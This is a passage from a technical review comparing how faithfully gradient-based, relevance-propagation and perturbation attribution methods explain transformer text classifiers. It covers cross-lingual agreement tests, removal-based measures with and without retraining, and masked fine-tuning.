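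Ali and colleagues took only the embeddings and tokenizer from BERT, so their classifiers weren't ordinary fine-tuned BERT models. Their SST-2 classifier reached 81.3% accuracy, compared with 93.1% for the BERT model that Bastings and colleagues trained on the original data. Ali and colleagues didn't test gradient norms or integrated gradients, so their results show that the rules improve gradient × input, but not that the improved version beats a gradient norm.

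They applied the method to a public DistilBERT sentiment classifier to look for bias in how it treated names. They found no consistent difference between male and female names. But common Western male names such as "lee" and "barry" pushed predictions furthest towards "positive", while "chan" and "castro" were among those pushing them furthest towards "negative". They had no independent measure of how the classifier used these names.

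Using both rules is, if anything, faster than ordinary gradient × input. On SST-2, an explanation took 0.012 seconds with the rules and 0.017 seconds without them, because treating some terms as constants leaves fewer derivatives to compute.

### Letting evidence through the attention weights

If the attention weights are treated as constants, the scores cannot show why the model attended to one word rather than another. A word that matters mainly because it directs attention to other words would get too little credit. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) therefore also passes relevance back through the attention weights.

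For the softmax that turns attention scores $a_i$ into weights $p_i$, their rule is

$$R(a_i) = a_i\Big(R(p_i) - p_i \sum_j R(p_j)\Big)$$

Gradient × input applied to the softmax alone doesn't conserve the total. Achtibat and colleagues argue that it shouldn't. Even if all the attention scores are zero, the softmax outputs equal weights of 1/*N* for *N* tokens, so those scores can't be responsible for the whole output. They report that most variants that enforced conservation here were numerically unstable.

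Products need a different correction. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with single numbers. If *X* = 3, *Q* = 4*X* = 12 and *K* = 5*X* = 15, then *QK* = 180. Setting *X* to zero would lower the product by 180, but gradient × input gives 360 because it counts *X* once through *Q* and again through *K*. Halving the gradient gives the correct value of 180.

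Transformers multiply in this way when they compare queries with keys to get attention scores, when they apply attention weights to value vectors, and in the gated feed-forward layers of many recent models. Halving is only approximate in these cases, because a given part of the input may affect one factor more than the other.

The feed-forward layers also contain activation functions such as GELU. Arras and colleagues point out that early versions of LRP for transformers, including Ali and colleagues' implementation, had no special rule for these functions. Later versions handle them with the same output-to-input ratio that LRP uses for tanh.

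These rules have become fairly standard. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) uses the activation rule, halving and a constant normalization factor, and it includes the constant factor to stop its estimates from collapsing. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes another method, relevance patching, as gradient × input with a modified backward pass. Both papers use the rules to study components inside language models, so they aren't evidence about word scores for classifiers.

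### Two words with the same information

Edin and colleagues add a rule for redundant tokens. Suppose a head gives two tokens attention weights of 0.5 each, and both carry the same information. Suppressing either attention score moves its weight to the other token and leaves the output unchanged, although suppressing both would change it. Occlusion has the same problem with "a superb, wonderful film", because removing one adjective leaves the other in place.

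With $g_k$ for the derivative of the output with respect to weight $p_k$, the derivative with respect to attention score $a_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial a_j} = p_j \sum_{k \ne j} p_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

If the tokens with substantial weights all have about the same *g*, the differences are close to zero and the gradient nearly vanishes. For example, if the weights are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and the values of *g* are 1, 1 and 0, the derivative for the first token is 0.49 × 0.02, or about 0.01.

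Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), recomputes the weights for the backward pass after dividing the attention scores by a temperature of 2. The weights become more even, at about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09, and the derivative rises to about 0.04, ignoring a constant factor. GIM also halves the gradient at products and treats the normalization factor as a constant. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that it is appropriate to estimate the effect of changing several attention scores together only if they would in fact change together, and that GIM assumes they would.

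They tested GIM on seven language models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using up to 300 texts per dataset that all of the models classified correctly. Their comprehensiveness is the average relative fall in output as whitespace embeddings replace the tokens one by one, from the highest score to the lowest. Their sufficiency starts with the lowest-scored tokens instead. These definitions differ from those in ERASER, so the values aren't comparable with earlier ones. The table gives averages over the five Llama and Qwen models, calculated from the paper's results:

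| Score | Comprehensiveness: film reviews | Comprehensiveness: hate speech | Comprehensiveness: tweets | Sufficiency: film reviews | Sufficiency: hate speech | Sufficiency: tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | .43 | .47 | .51 | .65 | .65 | .71 |
| Integrated gradients | .39 | .41 | .55 | .53 | .62 | .65 |
| AttnLRP | .74 | .68 | .69 | .34 | .45 | .55 |
| GIM | .76 | .68 | .71 | .29 | .41 | .54 |

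Both modified methods did much better than ordinary gradients on film reviews and hate speech, and somewhat better on tweets. The differences between the modified methods were small and varied by model. Part of their lead over integrated gradients comes from the smaller Qwen model, where integrated gradients had a comprehensiveness of zero on film reviews and hate speech. That looks more like a problem with the set-up than a fair result. On film reviews with the smaller Gemma model, integrated gradients and GIM both had a comprehensiveness of .60, compared with .15 for gradient × input.

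Edin and colleagues also removed one modification at a time, on five of the models. These are the comprehensiveness values for film reviews:

| Version | Gemma 2B | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full GIM | .60 | .71 | .78 | .83 | .76 |
| Normalization factor not constant | .59 | .63 | .49 | .61 | .88 |
| No halving at products | .27 | .62 | .62 | .37 | .35 |
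| No temperature change | .55 | .68 | .78 | .82 | .73 |

The temperature change, GIM's main new idea, made little difference here. Halving mattered for every model. Treating the normalization factor as constant helped three of the models a good deal, but the larger Qwen had better comprehensiveness without this rule on five of the six datasets. On film reviews, dropping the rule worsened that model's sufficiency from .31 to .43, so whether the rule helped it depends on the measure.

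The evidence for these methods still lacks a comparison with gradient norms on text classification. Edin and colleagues did not include norms. They list Ali and colleagues' method among those they compared, but their results contain no scores for it. The closest comparison is the subject–verb agreement test, in which AttnLRP tied with the gradient norm on BERT and far outperformed it on Llama.

The modified methods need little extra computation. Achtibat and colleagues estimate that AttnLRP takes about as much computation as a single backward pass. Edin and colleagues give a similar estimate for using GIM to locate components inside a model, which adds only storing the normalization factors and recomputing the softmax. Scoring words uses the same modified backward pass. The main difficulty is programming the methods, because their rules have to match each model's architecture. AttnLRP, for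 instance, had no implementation for Gemma, so Edin and colleagues could not test it on the two Gemma models.

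## Agreement between translations of the same sentence

The gap between gradient × input and the norms in BERT also appears in Zaman and Belinkov's translation test, which checks whether matching words in two languages get similar scores. The test relies on Jacovi and Goldberg's principle that an attribution method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs that have similar outputs.

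### From two languages to one correlation

Zaman and Belinkov studied natural language inference, the sentence-pair task used in e-SNLI. They fine-tuned mBERT, a version of BERT for 104 languages, and XLM-R, a version of RoBERTa for 100 languages, on English sentence pairs. They fine-tuned each model three times with different random seeds, then tested it on XNLI, a dataset of such pairs in English and 14 translations. The main results use Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French, which were among the languages on which both models performed best.

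For each text, they computed the scores in both languages and used a word-alignment program to match the words. If several foreign words matched one English word, they added the foreign scores. Here is an example with invented scores:

| English word | the | train | leaves | at | 8pm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English score | .1 | .5 | .4 | .2 | .8 |
| German words | der | Zug | fährt, ab | um | 20, Uhr |
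| German score | .2 | .6 | .3 + .4 = .7 | .1 | .5 + .4 = .9 |
| English rank | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| German rank | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

Spearman's rank correlation then measures how well the two rankings agree. With $d_i$ for the difference between the two ranks of word *i* and *n* for the number of words, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{5 \times 24} = 0.8$$

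A value of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The published figures are averages over texts, languages and models.

### Norms agree across languages and signed scores mostly don't

Zaman and Belinkov computed gradients of both the score of the model's top prediction and the loss for the correct label. The last two columns give the top-prediction results separately for each model.

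| Score | Top prediction | Loss | mBERT | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InputXGradient, L2 | .7202 | .7208 | .7067 | .7336 |
| Layer activation, L2 | .6965 | .6965 | .6992 | .6938 |
| Integrated gradients, L2 | .6095 | .5636 | .5910 | .6279 |
| Saliency, mean | .5676 | .5680 | .6269 | .5082 |
| Saliency, L2 | .5664 | .5670 | .6276 | .5053 |
| Guided backpropagation, L2 | .5664 | .5670 | .6276 | .5053 |
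| Layer activation, mean | .5552 | .5552 | .6974 | .4130 |
| Shapley value sampling | .2283 | .2742 | .3734 | .0833 |
| Integrated gradients, mean | .1878 | .2439 | .1860 | .1897 |
| Occlusion | .1480 | .2049 | .2281 | .0680 |
| InputXGradient, mean | .0588 | .0756 | .0562 | .0615 |
| LIME | .0421 | .0677 | .0659 | .0182 |
| Guided backpropagation, mean | .0026 | .0020 | .0024 | .0028 |

Zaman and Belinkov conclude that the product norm (InputXGradient with L2) is the most faithful score. Agreement for gradient × input (the mean of InputXGradient) was close to zero. Layer normalization may explain this too, because it can make a word's score depend on its position, and matching words often appear in different positions in the two languages.

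The perturbation methods had poor settings. LIME used only 50 altered copies of each text, although Bastings and colleagues had found large gains from using up to 1,000, and all three methods replaced hidden words with the padding token. LIME and Shapley value sampling also draw their perturbations at random, so their scores have separate random errors in each language, which pull the correlation towards zero. A low correlation may therefore reflect this noise, and more samples could raise it.

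A third problem affects all scores that depend on the class. The principle applies only to inputs with similar outputs, but the published formula averages over all texts, including those where the model predicted different labels for the two versions. mBERT classified 81.5% of the English pairs correctly and 69.5% of the Bulgarian ones, so its prediction must have changed for at least 12% of the pairs. In those cases the top-prediction scores are for two different classes, and a faithful method should give different scores.

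This may be why differentiating the loss raised the correlations for gradient × input, integrated gradients with the mean, and all three perturbation methods. The loss is computed from the correct label, which is the same in both languages. Zaman and Belinkov attribute the improvement to greater faithfulness, but some of it probably comes from comparing explanations of the same class.

### The effect of taking absolute values

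In the table, saliency and guided backpropagation both score .5664 with L2 aggregation, but with mean aggregation they score .5676 and .0026, respectively. Zaman and Belinkov don't discuss this contrast, though it is the study's cleanest evidence about aggregation.

The likely explanation is the same as for BERT in the comparison by Atanasova and colleagues: guided backpropagation had no ReLUs to modify, so it returned the signed gradient, while saliency took absolute values. Atanasova and colleagues didn't name their software, but Zaman and Belinkov used Captum, and their saliency formula includes the absolute value. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists GELU as XLM-R's default activation function, so the explanation can apply to that model too.

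This is an inference, but the results in the appendices are consistent with it. If both methods start from the same gradient, their L2 scores should match in every experiment, since an L2 norm ignores signs. The scores match for both models, both outputs and all seven languages in the paper, as do the results on both removal measures and the agreement with human highlights. Taking absolute values before averaging thus raised the correlation from about zero to .57.

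The signed mean's correlation is also closer to zero than an arbitrary sign convention would explain. Both versions of a text go through the same model, so if matching words had similar gradients, their signed means would agree under any convention. But the 28 average correlations for individual languages, models and outputs all lie between −.0045 and .0082. A signed mean computed before the first layer normalization consists only of rounding errors, which would produce correlations this close to zero.

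### Agreement without faithfulness

Layer activation's second place is a serious objection to the test. Zaman and Belinkov applied this method to the embedding layer, where it returns the embedding itself. Its L2 score is the length of a word's embedding, which doesn't depend on the predicted class or on anything the later layers compute. A word's score would be the same whether the model predicted "contradiction" or "entailment", so it can't faithfully explain either prediction. Yet the method had a correlation of .6965, higher than the gradient norms' .57.

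Fine-tuning also seems to have barely changed this score. Its correlation varied by less than .001 between seeds, so a model that had never learned the task would probably give a similar result. The scores probably agree because words and their translations share properties that would affect any model. For example, "the" and "der" are both very frequent, and their embeddings may have similar lengths for that reason alone.

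Jacovi and Goldberg's principle doesn't rule this out, because explanations can be consistent without being faithful. In the translation test, a higher correlation counts as greater faithfulness, and that needs a separate argument.

Zaman and Belinkov ran two checks on the test. In the first, they aligned the words at random, and the correlations fell to nearly zero. This confirms that correct alignment matters, but random alignment would remove agreement due to word frequency as well as agreement due to the model's reasoning. In the second, they took groups of eight texts and compared the model's final-layer vectors for each group with those for its translation and for ten random groups in the translation's language. The vectors matched the right translation more often for multilingual models than for monolingual ones. Translations are thus broadly similar inputs, but the check doesn't show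 that the model uses corresponding words in both languages to choose a label.

The results for less accurate languages point the same way. Zaman and Belinkov repeated the test with Thai, Swahili and Urdu and found that the average correlation was lower where the models were less accurate (*r* = .83 over seven languages). The last row of this table, calculated from their appendix, gives the correlations for embedding length alone:

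| | Bulgarian | German | Spanish | French | Thai | Swahili | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | .73 | .74 | .77 | .76 | .63 | .58 | .62 |
| Average correlation, all scores | .36 | .38 | .41 | .40 | .14 | .27 | .25 |
| Correlation, embedding length | .67 | .70 | .71 | .70 | .21 | .52 | .53 |

The average over all scores correlates more strongly with embedding length (*r* = .97) than with accuracy, though including embedding length in the average slightly inflates this figure. Embedding length ignores the prediction but shows almost the same drop in the weaker languages, so the drop may have nothing to do with how faithfully the other methods explain the model. Thai has the lowest correlations, although the model is more accurate on Thai than on Swahili. Thai is written without spaces between words, and worse word alignment may be part of the reason.

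The objection also undermines the product norm's lead over the plain gradient norm, because the product norm includes the embedding. The product norm scored .02 higher than embedding length alone. For mBERT, one of the two activation scores did better than the product norm in Spanish, French, Swahili and Urdu. Layer normalization distorts the plain gradient norm according to the length of a token's vector, which is a separate argument for the product norm. But the translation test can't show whether the product norm scored higher than the plain gradient norm for that reason or because embedding lengths agree across languages.

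These scores do differ in how well they match human highlights. Zaman and Belinkov measured average precision against the highlighted words in e-SNLI, using English BERT models. The product norm scored .651 and the gradient norms .653, but embedding length scored only .437 and the signed mean .413. The gradient evidently adds something that embedding length lacks, although agreement with people is evidence of plausibility only. The product norm was within .002 of the most plausible score, which qualifies the paper's conclusion that different methods are best for plausibility and faithfulness.

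The objection doesn't apply to the contrast between the two saliency means, because both come from the same gradients and neither includes the embedding. The contrast shows that discarding the signs preserves information that the signed mean loses, but not how much of that information concerns the prediction. One way to find out would be to run the test on a model with a randomly initialized output layer and see how far the correlation falls.

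### Removal measures that barely separated the scores

Zaman and Belinkov also computed comprehensiveness and sufficiency on the English texts. Averaged over the two models, comprehensiveness for the top prediction ranged from .278 to .316 and sufficiency from .248 to .321. They report a standard deviation across methods of .01 for comprehensiveness and .02 for sufficiency, compared with .25 for the translation test. They attribute the small differences to deleting words, which creates out-of-distribution inputs and so adds noise that hides the differences between methods. They also think deleting words unfairly favours perturbation methods.

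The noise is large. Comprehensiveness varied by up to .039 between seeds, more than the average difference between methods. The signed mean, which should be close to a random ranking, had a comprehensiveness of .285, compared with .316 for the L2 norm. For mBERT, the mean of a word's embedding, another score that ignores the prediction, had the best sufficiency for the top prediction (.202).

The translation test's wider spread doesn't make it a better measure of faithfulness. Part of that spread arises because the test separates scores that follow a word's identity from scores that don't. The three measures also have different scales, since a correlation can range from −1 to 1, while comprehensiveness is limited by how far the probability can fall.

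The short texts may also have narrowed the differences. XNLI pairs have around 30 tokens, so the two smallest of the five ERASER cut-offs, 1% and 5%, remove almost nothing.

Removing words can also reveal differences between the scores on this task. When Atanasova and colleagues masked words in e-SNLI texts, the L2 norm did far better than the signed mean. They used a different dataset, masked words instead of deleting them, and tracked F1 instead of probability. Any of these could explain why the two scores were far apart in their study and close together in the other.

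### Translated text in later work

Zaman and Belinkov used their results to build e-XNLI, a version of XNLI with highlighted words in 15 languages. They selected the English highlights with the L2 norm of an mBERT model's gradient and transferred them to the other languages through word alignment. When human annotators checked 30 examples in each of four languages, the highlights' F1 ranged from .68 in Arabic to .85 in Russian. A plausibility test on this dataset would favour the L2 norm because the highlights were selected with it, and in English the norm would get a perfect score by construction.

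Later multilingual studies have used other tests of faithfulness. Zhao and Aletras (2024), in *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models*, describe the translation test but instead measure the effect of removing words, divided by the effect when the scores are random. They averaged five attribution methods over three tasks per language. In French, the comprehensiveness ratio was 1.51 for a monolingual RoBERTa but 1.06 for XLM-R, so on XLM-R the top-ranked words were barely better than random ones. In Chinese, XLM-R's ratio was exactly 1. The five methods include gradient × input and integrated gradients with a zero-vector baseline, which both often do badly in transformers, so a gradient norm might have done better.

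mBERT showed the opposite pattern, with higher comprehensiveness than monolingual BERT in four of the five languages. Zhao and Aletras suggest that differences in how the models split words into tokens may explain some of these gaps. Results from a multilingual model therefore can't be assumed to hold for a monolingual one, even for the same language and the same attribution method.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, use translation to keep the content fixed when comparing languages. They measure how often the top-scored words preserve a prediction better than random words do, so 50% is chance. For GPT-2 on reviews originally written in each language, this win rate was 15.8% in French and 52.4% in German. On 200 English sentences translated into both languages, it was 37.6% in French and 34.1% in German. The apparent advantage of German disappeared, so differences between the original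 reviews probably accounted for much of it.

*Lost in Interpretation* (2026) also matches content across languages. It translates e-SNLI, the HateXplain hate-speech dataset and a fact-checking dataset from English into Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali, and keeps the original labels. Keeping the labels is riskier for hate speech than for fact-checking, because machine translation can soften a slur and so remove the word that justified the label.

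## Tests that remove words, with and without retraining

Zaman and Belinkov suspected that deleting words had obscured the differences between scores, and the same problem could affect every test that removes words. If a classifier was trained only on complete reviews, masking "superb" may lower the probability of "positive" because the classifier relied on that word, or because a review with a missing word is unlike its training data.

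### How much the damage matters

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that the objection should be stated more carefully. If replacing a word lowers a single trained model's probability, the replacement clearly caused the drop. But masked texts are out-of-distribution, meaning that nothing like them occurred in training, so the model's response to them depends heavily on chance factors such as its random initial weights. People expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data, so a score that partly reflects these chance factors misleads them.

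Suppose BERT is trained to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary. Masking any word leaves only a mask token, so the word's importance is the model's class probability for the word minus its class probability for the mask token. No training example contained a mask, so the probability for the mask token is more or less arbitrary. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency have the same problem, since both compare a complete text with a version that has words removed.

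The amount of damage depends on how one removes the words. Hase and colleagues trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa models on each of two datasets, SST-2 and SNLI (the sentence pairs to which e-SNLI adds human highlights). They then removed random tokens in five ways and measured the drop in accuracy:

- replacing the token with a mask token;
- blocking attention to the token, so that no other token can use it;
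- deleting the token, which shortens the text;
- replacing its embedding with a zero vector;
- letting BERT fill the gap with plausible words and averaging the predictions.

Mask tokens and blocked attention lowered accuracy the least. For BERT on SST-2, zero vectors lowered it by up to 10.5 points more than mask tokens did. This may help explain why occlusion, which used zeros, did so badly for BERT in the comparison by Atanasova and colleagues. Filling the gaps with plausible words often lowered accuracy by 10 points more than the best option did. That result is harder to interpret, because BERT may replace "superb" with "dull", which is real evidence for the wrong class rather than damage.

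Their remedy, counterfactual training, trains the model on damaged texts too. Each text appears twice in its training batch, once complete and once with only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50% of its tokens, and both copies have the same label. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. Accuracy on texts with missing tokens rose by up to 22.9 points, and the method of removal then made almost no difference. A damaged copy may lack the words that justified its label, but a well-trained model should make less confident predictions for such copies.

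The remedy is less useful to someone whose classifier is already in use, because the scores would then explain a different model.

### Gradients, LIME and direct search

Hase and colleagues then compared attribution scores with search methods, which look directly for a set of tokens that does well on the measure. Random search tries random sets and keeps the best one. Parallel local search starts from ten random sets, swaps tokens in each set for tokens outside it, and keeps a swap only if the measure improves.

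These are the results, in percentage points, for BERT on SNLI and on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about a passage. "Ordinary" models were trained only on complete texts, while "masked" models had counterfactual training.

| Method | SNLI sufficiency, ordinary | SNLI sufficiency, masked | SNLI compr., ordinary | SNLI compr., masked | BoolQ sufficiency, ordinary | BoolQ sufficiency, masked | BoolQ compr., ordinary | BoolQ compr., masked |
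|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed gradient | 59.4 | 63.4 | 7.1 | 5.8 | 30.8 | 16.4 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 | 34.0 | 43.2 | 20.8 | 9.1 | 16.8 | 12.2 |
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 | 82.2 | 75.3 | 2.2 | −1.6 | 52.0 | 36.3 |
| Random search | −1.5 | 15.4 | 87.4 | 84.6 | −0.6 | −2.5 | 55.8 | 31.6 |
| Parallel local search | −1.7 | 14.2 | 88.0 | 86.2 | −1.2 | −3.5 | 72.8 | 47.8 |

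(Lower is better for sufficiency, higher for comprehensiveness.)

The method in the first row sums the signed derivatives of the probability, so it ranks tokens in the same order as the signed mean. Its poor results for BERT are therefore expected, and they are not evidence about gradient norms, which the study did not include. Integrated gradients used a baseline of mask tokens but also explained the probability, although Bastings and colleagues had found that the logit works much better with that baseline.

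LIME did worse than random search on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. On SNLI, random search's sufficiency was −1.5 for the ordinary model, negative because the model was more confident when given the best random fragment than when given the complete pair. After counterfactual training, the figure rose to 15.4. Random search had evidently found fragments that made the ordinary model behave oddly, and training on damaged texts removed some of this behavior. The training also changed which method did better on BoolQ, where random search had better comprehensiveness than LIME on the ordinary model but worse on the masked one.

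The search methods had an advantage in the table because they could run the model 1,000 times for each of four sizes of token set, whereas LIME had about 1,000 runs in total. With equal totals, search did better than LIME in 15 of 24 comparisons and worse in 8. Search also returns a set of tokens instead of a score for each one, and it finds a different set for each measure.

Hase and colleagues tried every possible set of words for short SST-2 sentences to find the best possible values. Parallel local search came within 0.01 of these values, and LIME came within about 3 to 4 points. So on short texts, a ranking not optimized for the test can come fairly close to the best possible.

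### Masking, retraining and masking again

Another way to make masked texts familiar to the model is to retrain it each time words are masked. Hooker and colleagues proposed this for images in 2019 as ROAR ("remove and retrain"). ROAR masks the top-scored part of every input, trains a new model on the masked inputs and checks whether performance falls further than with random masking.

ROAR fails when a text contains the same evidence twice. Suppose that a model relies on "superb" and ignores "wonderful" in the same review. A faithful score ranks only "superb" highly, but after its removal the new model learns to use "wonderful" and does just as well. The score then looks unfaithful. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, solve this with Recursive ROAR, which computes the scores again after each round:

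1. Train a model and score the tokens of every text, including the training texts.
2. Mask the top 10% of tokens.
3. Train a new model on the masked texts and measure its performance.
4. Score the remaining tokens with the new model, mask another 10%, and repeat until every token is masked.

In the example, the second model relies on "wonderful", so a faithful score now ranks that word first and the next round masks it. The hospital records labelled for diabetes are long and repetitive, and the gradient did better than random masking on them only with the recursive version.

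The summary measure, called RACU, compares two areas. It starts from the curve of performance under random masking:

$$\text{RACU} = \frac{\text{area between the random curve and the score's curve}}{\text{area between the random curve and performance with everything masked}}$$

An importance score gets 0% if it is no better than random, and 100% if the first tokens masked bring performance down to the level of a fully masked text.

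Madsen and colleagues tested a bidirectional LSTM with attention and RoBERTa-base on eight datasets, training each model five times. The datasets include film reviews (SST and IMDB), hospital records (Anemia and Diabetes), and three bAbI tasks, which are artificial stories with questions whose answers depend on one, two or three sentences. Integrated gradients used 50 steps from a zero baseline.

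| Dataset | LSTM, attention | LSTM, gradient norm | LSTM, gradient × input | LSTM, integrated | RoBERTa, gradient norm | RoBERTa, gradient × input | RoBERTa, integrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 15.7 | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 18.6 | 32.9 |
| IMDB | 29.8 | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 16.9 | 35.1 |
| SNLI | 36.5 | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 41.0 | 56.7 |
| Anemia | 7.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.9 | 18.2 | 8.8 | 12.5 |
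| Diabetes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 33.7 | 11.4 | 57.9 | 53.4 | 26.1 |
| bAbI-1 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 71.2 | 59.1 | 64.2 | 52.1 | 48.2 |
| bAbI-2 | 75.4 | 66.3 | 66.7 | 34.6 | 57.8 | 48.1 | 42.0 |
| bAbI-3 | 77.7 | 73.0 | 53.9 | 25.9 | 34.0 | 22.4 | −27.9 |

Two details of the scores affect how to read the table. The gradient norm is a relative of the usual L2 norm. Like Denil and colleagues, Madsen and colleagues differentiate with respect to the one-hot vector, but they then take the norm over the whole vocabulary:

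$$\sqrt{\sum_j (g \cdot w_j)^2}$$

where $w_j$ is the embedding of vocabulary word *j*. Unlike the L2 norm of *g*, this does not depend on the units of the embedding entries. The other detail is that gradient × input and integrated gradients were probably absolute values. The 2021 paper doesn't mention signs, but a later paper with the same first author lists these results among the unsigned scores.

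Madsen and colleagues conclude that faithfulness depends on both the task and the model, so no general recommendation is possible. Their LSTM results support this well. Integrated gradients and gradient × input were far better than the gradient norm on film reviews, but worse than random masking on SNLI. Attention weights, often described as unfaithful in earlier studies, were among the best scores for the LSTM on most datasets. For RoBERTa, integrated gradients beat the gradient norm on film reviews and SNLI but did worse on the other five datasets, and required roughly 50 times as much computation.

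The conclusion is too pessimistic about the comparison between the norm and gradient × input, though. For RoBERTa, the norm did better on all eight datasets, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap on five of them. This matches the earlier results for BERT, and the test used here avoids the main weakness of those results.

One weakness of Recursive ROAR is that masking can give away the correct label, because the scores explain that label. If "bad" is masked in negative reviews because it supports their label, but stays in positive ones such as "not bad at all", a new model can learn that "bad" means "positive". Performance then rises even though the texts contain less information. Madsen and colleagues saw a slight rise of this kind for RoBERTa on bAbI-3, where integrated gradients had their worst result. They argue that such leaks can only make a score look less faithful than it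 is.

Masking 10% of tokens at a time is also coarse. For RoBERTa on bAbI-3, masking about 30 tokens at once, chosen by gradient norm, lowered accuracy to 65%. Masking tokens one by one, with retraining each time, lowered it to 30% after ten tokens.

The more basic problem with retraining is that the new model can use any clue left in the text. Removing the words a score ranks highest therefore lowers performance when those words predict the label in the data, whether or not the original model used them. A fixed list of sentiment words, chosen without looking at any model, would probably do well on this test with IMDB. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that their test measures how faithful a score is for a type of model, not for one particular model.

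### A model that accepts masks from the start

In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) dropped the retraining. They fine-tune the model once, so that texts with any combination of masked tokens resemble its training data. They leave half of each training batch unmasked. For each text in the other half, they draw a masking rate between 0 and 100% and mask that share of the tokens at random. Counterfactual training had used only four fixed rates.

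Masked fine-tuning did not reduce performance on complete texts in any of the 16 datasets, though it needed more passes through the training data. Madsen and colleagues also tested models on fully masked texts, where a model should do at least as well as always guessing the most common class. Models with masked fine-tuning met this baseline, but ordinary RoBERTa models did not. The researchers then used a statistical test to compare the model's internal activations on masked test texts with those on randomly masked validation texts. This comparison matters because tokens masked according to an attribution score aren't chosen at random. The test found no sign that the masked texts were out-of-distribution for models with masked fine-tuning, except on a few datasets at 100% masking, but it can't prove that they were in-distribution.

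The faithfulness test is then Recursive ROAR without the retraining. It masks the top 10% of tokens, recomputes the scores with the same model, and repeats. No model is trained on the masked texts, so a leaked label does no harm, and the scores come from the model that a developer would deploy.

Madsen and colleagues also separate signed scores from their absolute values. The values in the table are RACU percentages for RoBERTa-base. Leave-one-out there means occlusion with a mask token. Beam search builds a masking order by trying to mask every remaining token at each step and keeping the ten most damaging partial orders.

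| Score | Signed? | SST-2 | IMDB | SNLI | bAbI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L2) | no | 40.4 | 47.8 | 62.2 | 96.3 |
| Gradient × input | yes | −12.2 | −6.2 | 9.2 | 65.7 |
| Gradient × input, absolute | no | 23.5 | 24.7 | 44.8 | 92.0 |
| Integrated gradients | yes | 105.6 | 77.3 | 113.5 | 136.3 |
| Integrated gradients, absolute | no | 45.3 | 35.4 | 62.3 | 98.3 |
| Leave-one-out | yes | 171.3 | 130.7 | 186.6 | 136.0 |
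| Leave-one-out, absolute | no | 54.9 | 39.8 | 73.6 | 96.3 |
| Beam search | yes | 187.3 | – | 205.2 | 139.2 |

The L1 norm was within 0.1 of the L2 norm on all four datasets. Beam search was too slow for IMDB.

Values above 100% are possible because masking words by a signed score can push the model towards the wrong class. In a positive review that also contains some criticism, the praise is masked first and the criticism remains, so the model predicts "negative". Accuracy can then fall below that of a model given only masks. With an unsigned score, the criticism is also masked early, which helps the model predict "positive". The test therefore favours signed scores, and it is fairest to compare scores only with others of the same type.

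Madsen and colleagues conclude that methods based on masking are consistently the most faithful. Their results clearly support this for signed scores. Among unsigned scores, however, the gradient norm did about as well as integrated gradients and was often close to leave-one-out. It beat leave-one-out on IMDB, Anemia and Diabetes, where texts are long. Long texts tend to repeat their evidence, which may be why masking single words works less well on them.

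The earlier experiments on BERT left open whether gradient × input fails because of its signs. The rows for this score show that the signs are part of the reason, since taking the absolute value closed more than half, but not all, of the gap to the norm on all four datasets. Discarding the signs made the results much worse for integrated gradients and leave-one-out, so their signs carry information that the signs of gradient × input do not.

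Layer normalization can explain the weakness of gradient × input on RoBERTa, which surprised Madsen and colleagues, as it can for BERT. RoBERTa also normalizes its input vectors before the first layer, so gradient × input can rank an influential word last. The test then masks that word last, and the word preserves the prediction until then, which could push the result below that of random masking.

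Integrated gradients also started from zeros here but did far better than gradient × input, although Bastings and colleagues had found the two methods identical for BERT. The results probably differ because Madsen and colleagues shrink only the word's one-hot vector and leave the position vector unchanged, so the sum of the word and position vectors changes direction along the path. Anyone who uses a zero baseline with BERT or RoBERTa should check whether their program scales the word vector alone or the whole sum.

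The two versions of the test can give very different results. For RoBERTa on bAbI-3, unsigned integrated gradients had a RACU of −27.9% with retraining and 100.9% without it. The models also differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the negative value came more from leaked labels or unstable training than from the importance score.

Masked fine-tuning relies on models that learned to handle mask tokens during pre-training, so it doesn't carry over directly to autoregressive models such as Llama, although Madsen and colleagues suggest ways to adapt it. The 2025 tests of GIM and AttnLRP on Llama, Qwen and Gemma replaced tokens with whitespace in models that hadn't been fine-tuned this way, so the objection about damaged texts still applies to their results.

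### Removing part of a word

A less drastic test erases only part of each word. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, set random entries of each token's embedding to zero, with a probability that depends on the token's attribution score. In soft comprehensiveness, a token with a score of 0.8 loses each entry with a probability of 0.8. In soft sufficiency, it keeps each entry with that probability. Both tests use the scores themselves, not only their order, and need no cut-off.

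Zhao and Aletras judged the measures by diagnosticity, which is how often a measure rates a real attribution method above random scores for the same text. They tested five methods on four datasets, using BERT and two related models.

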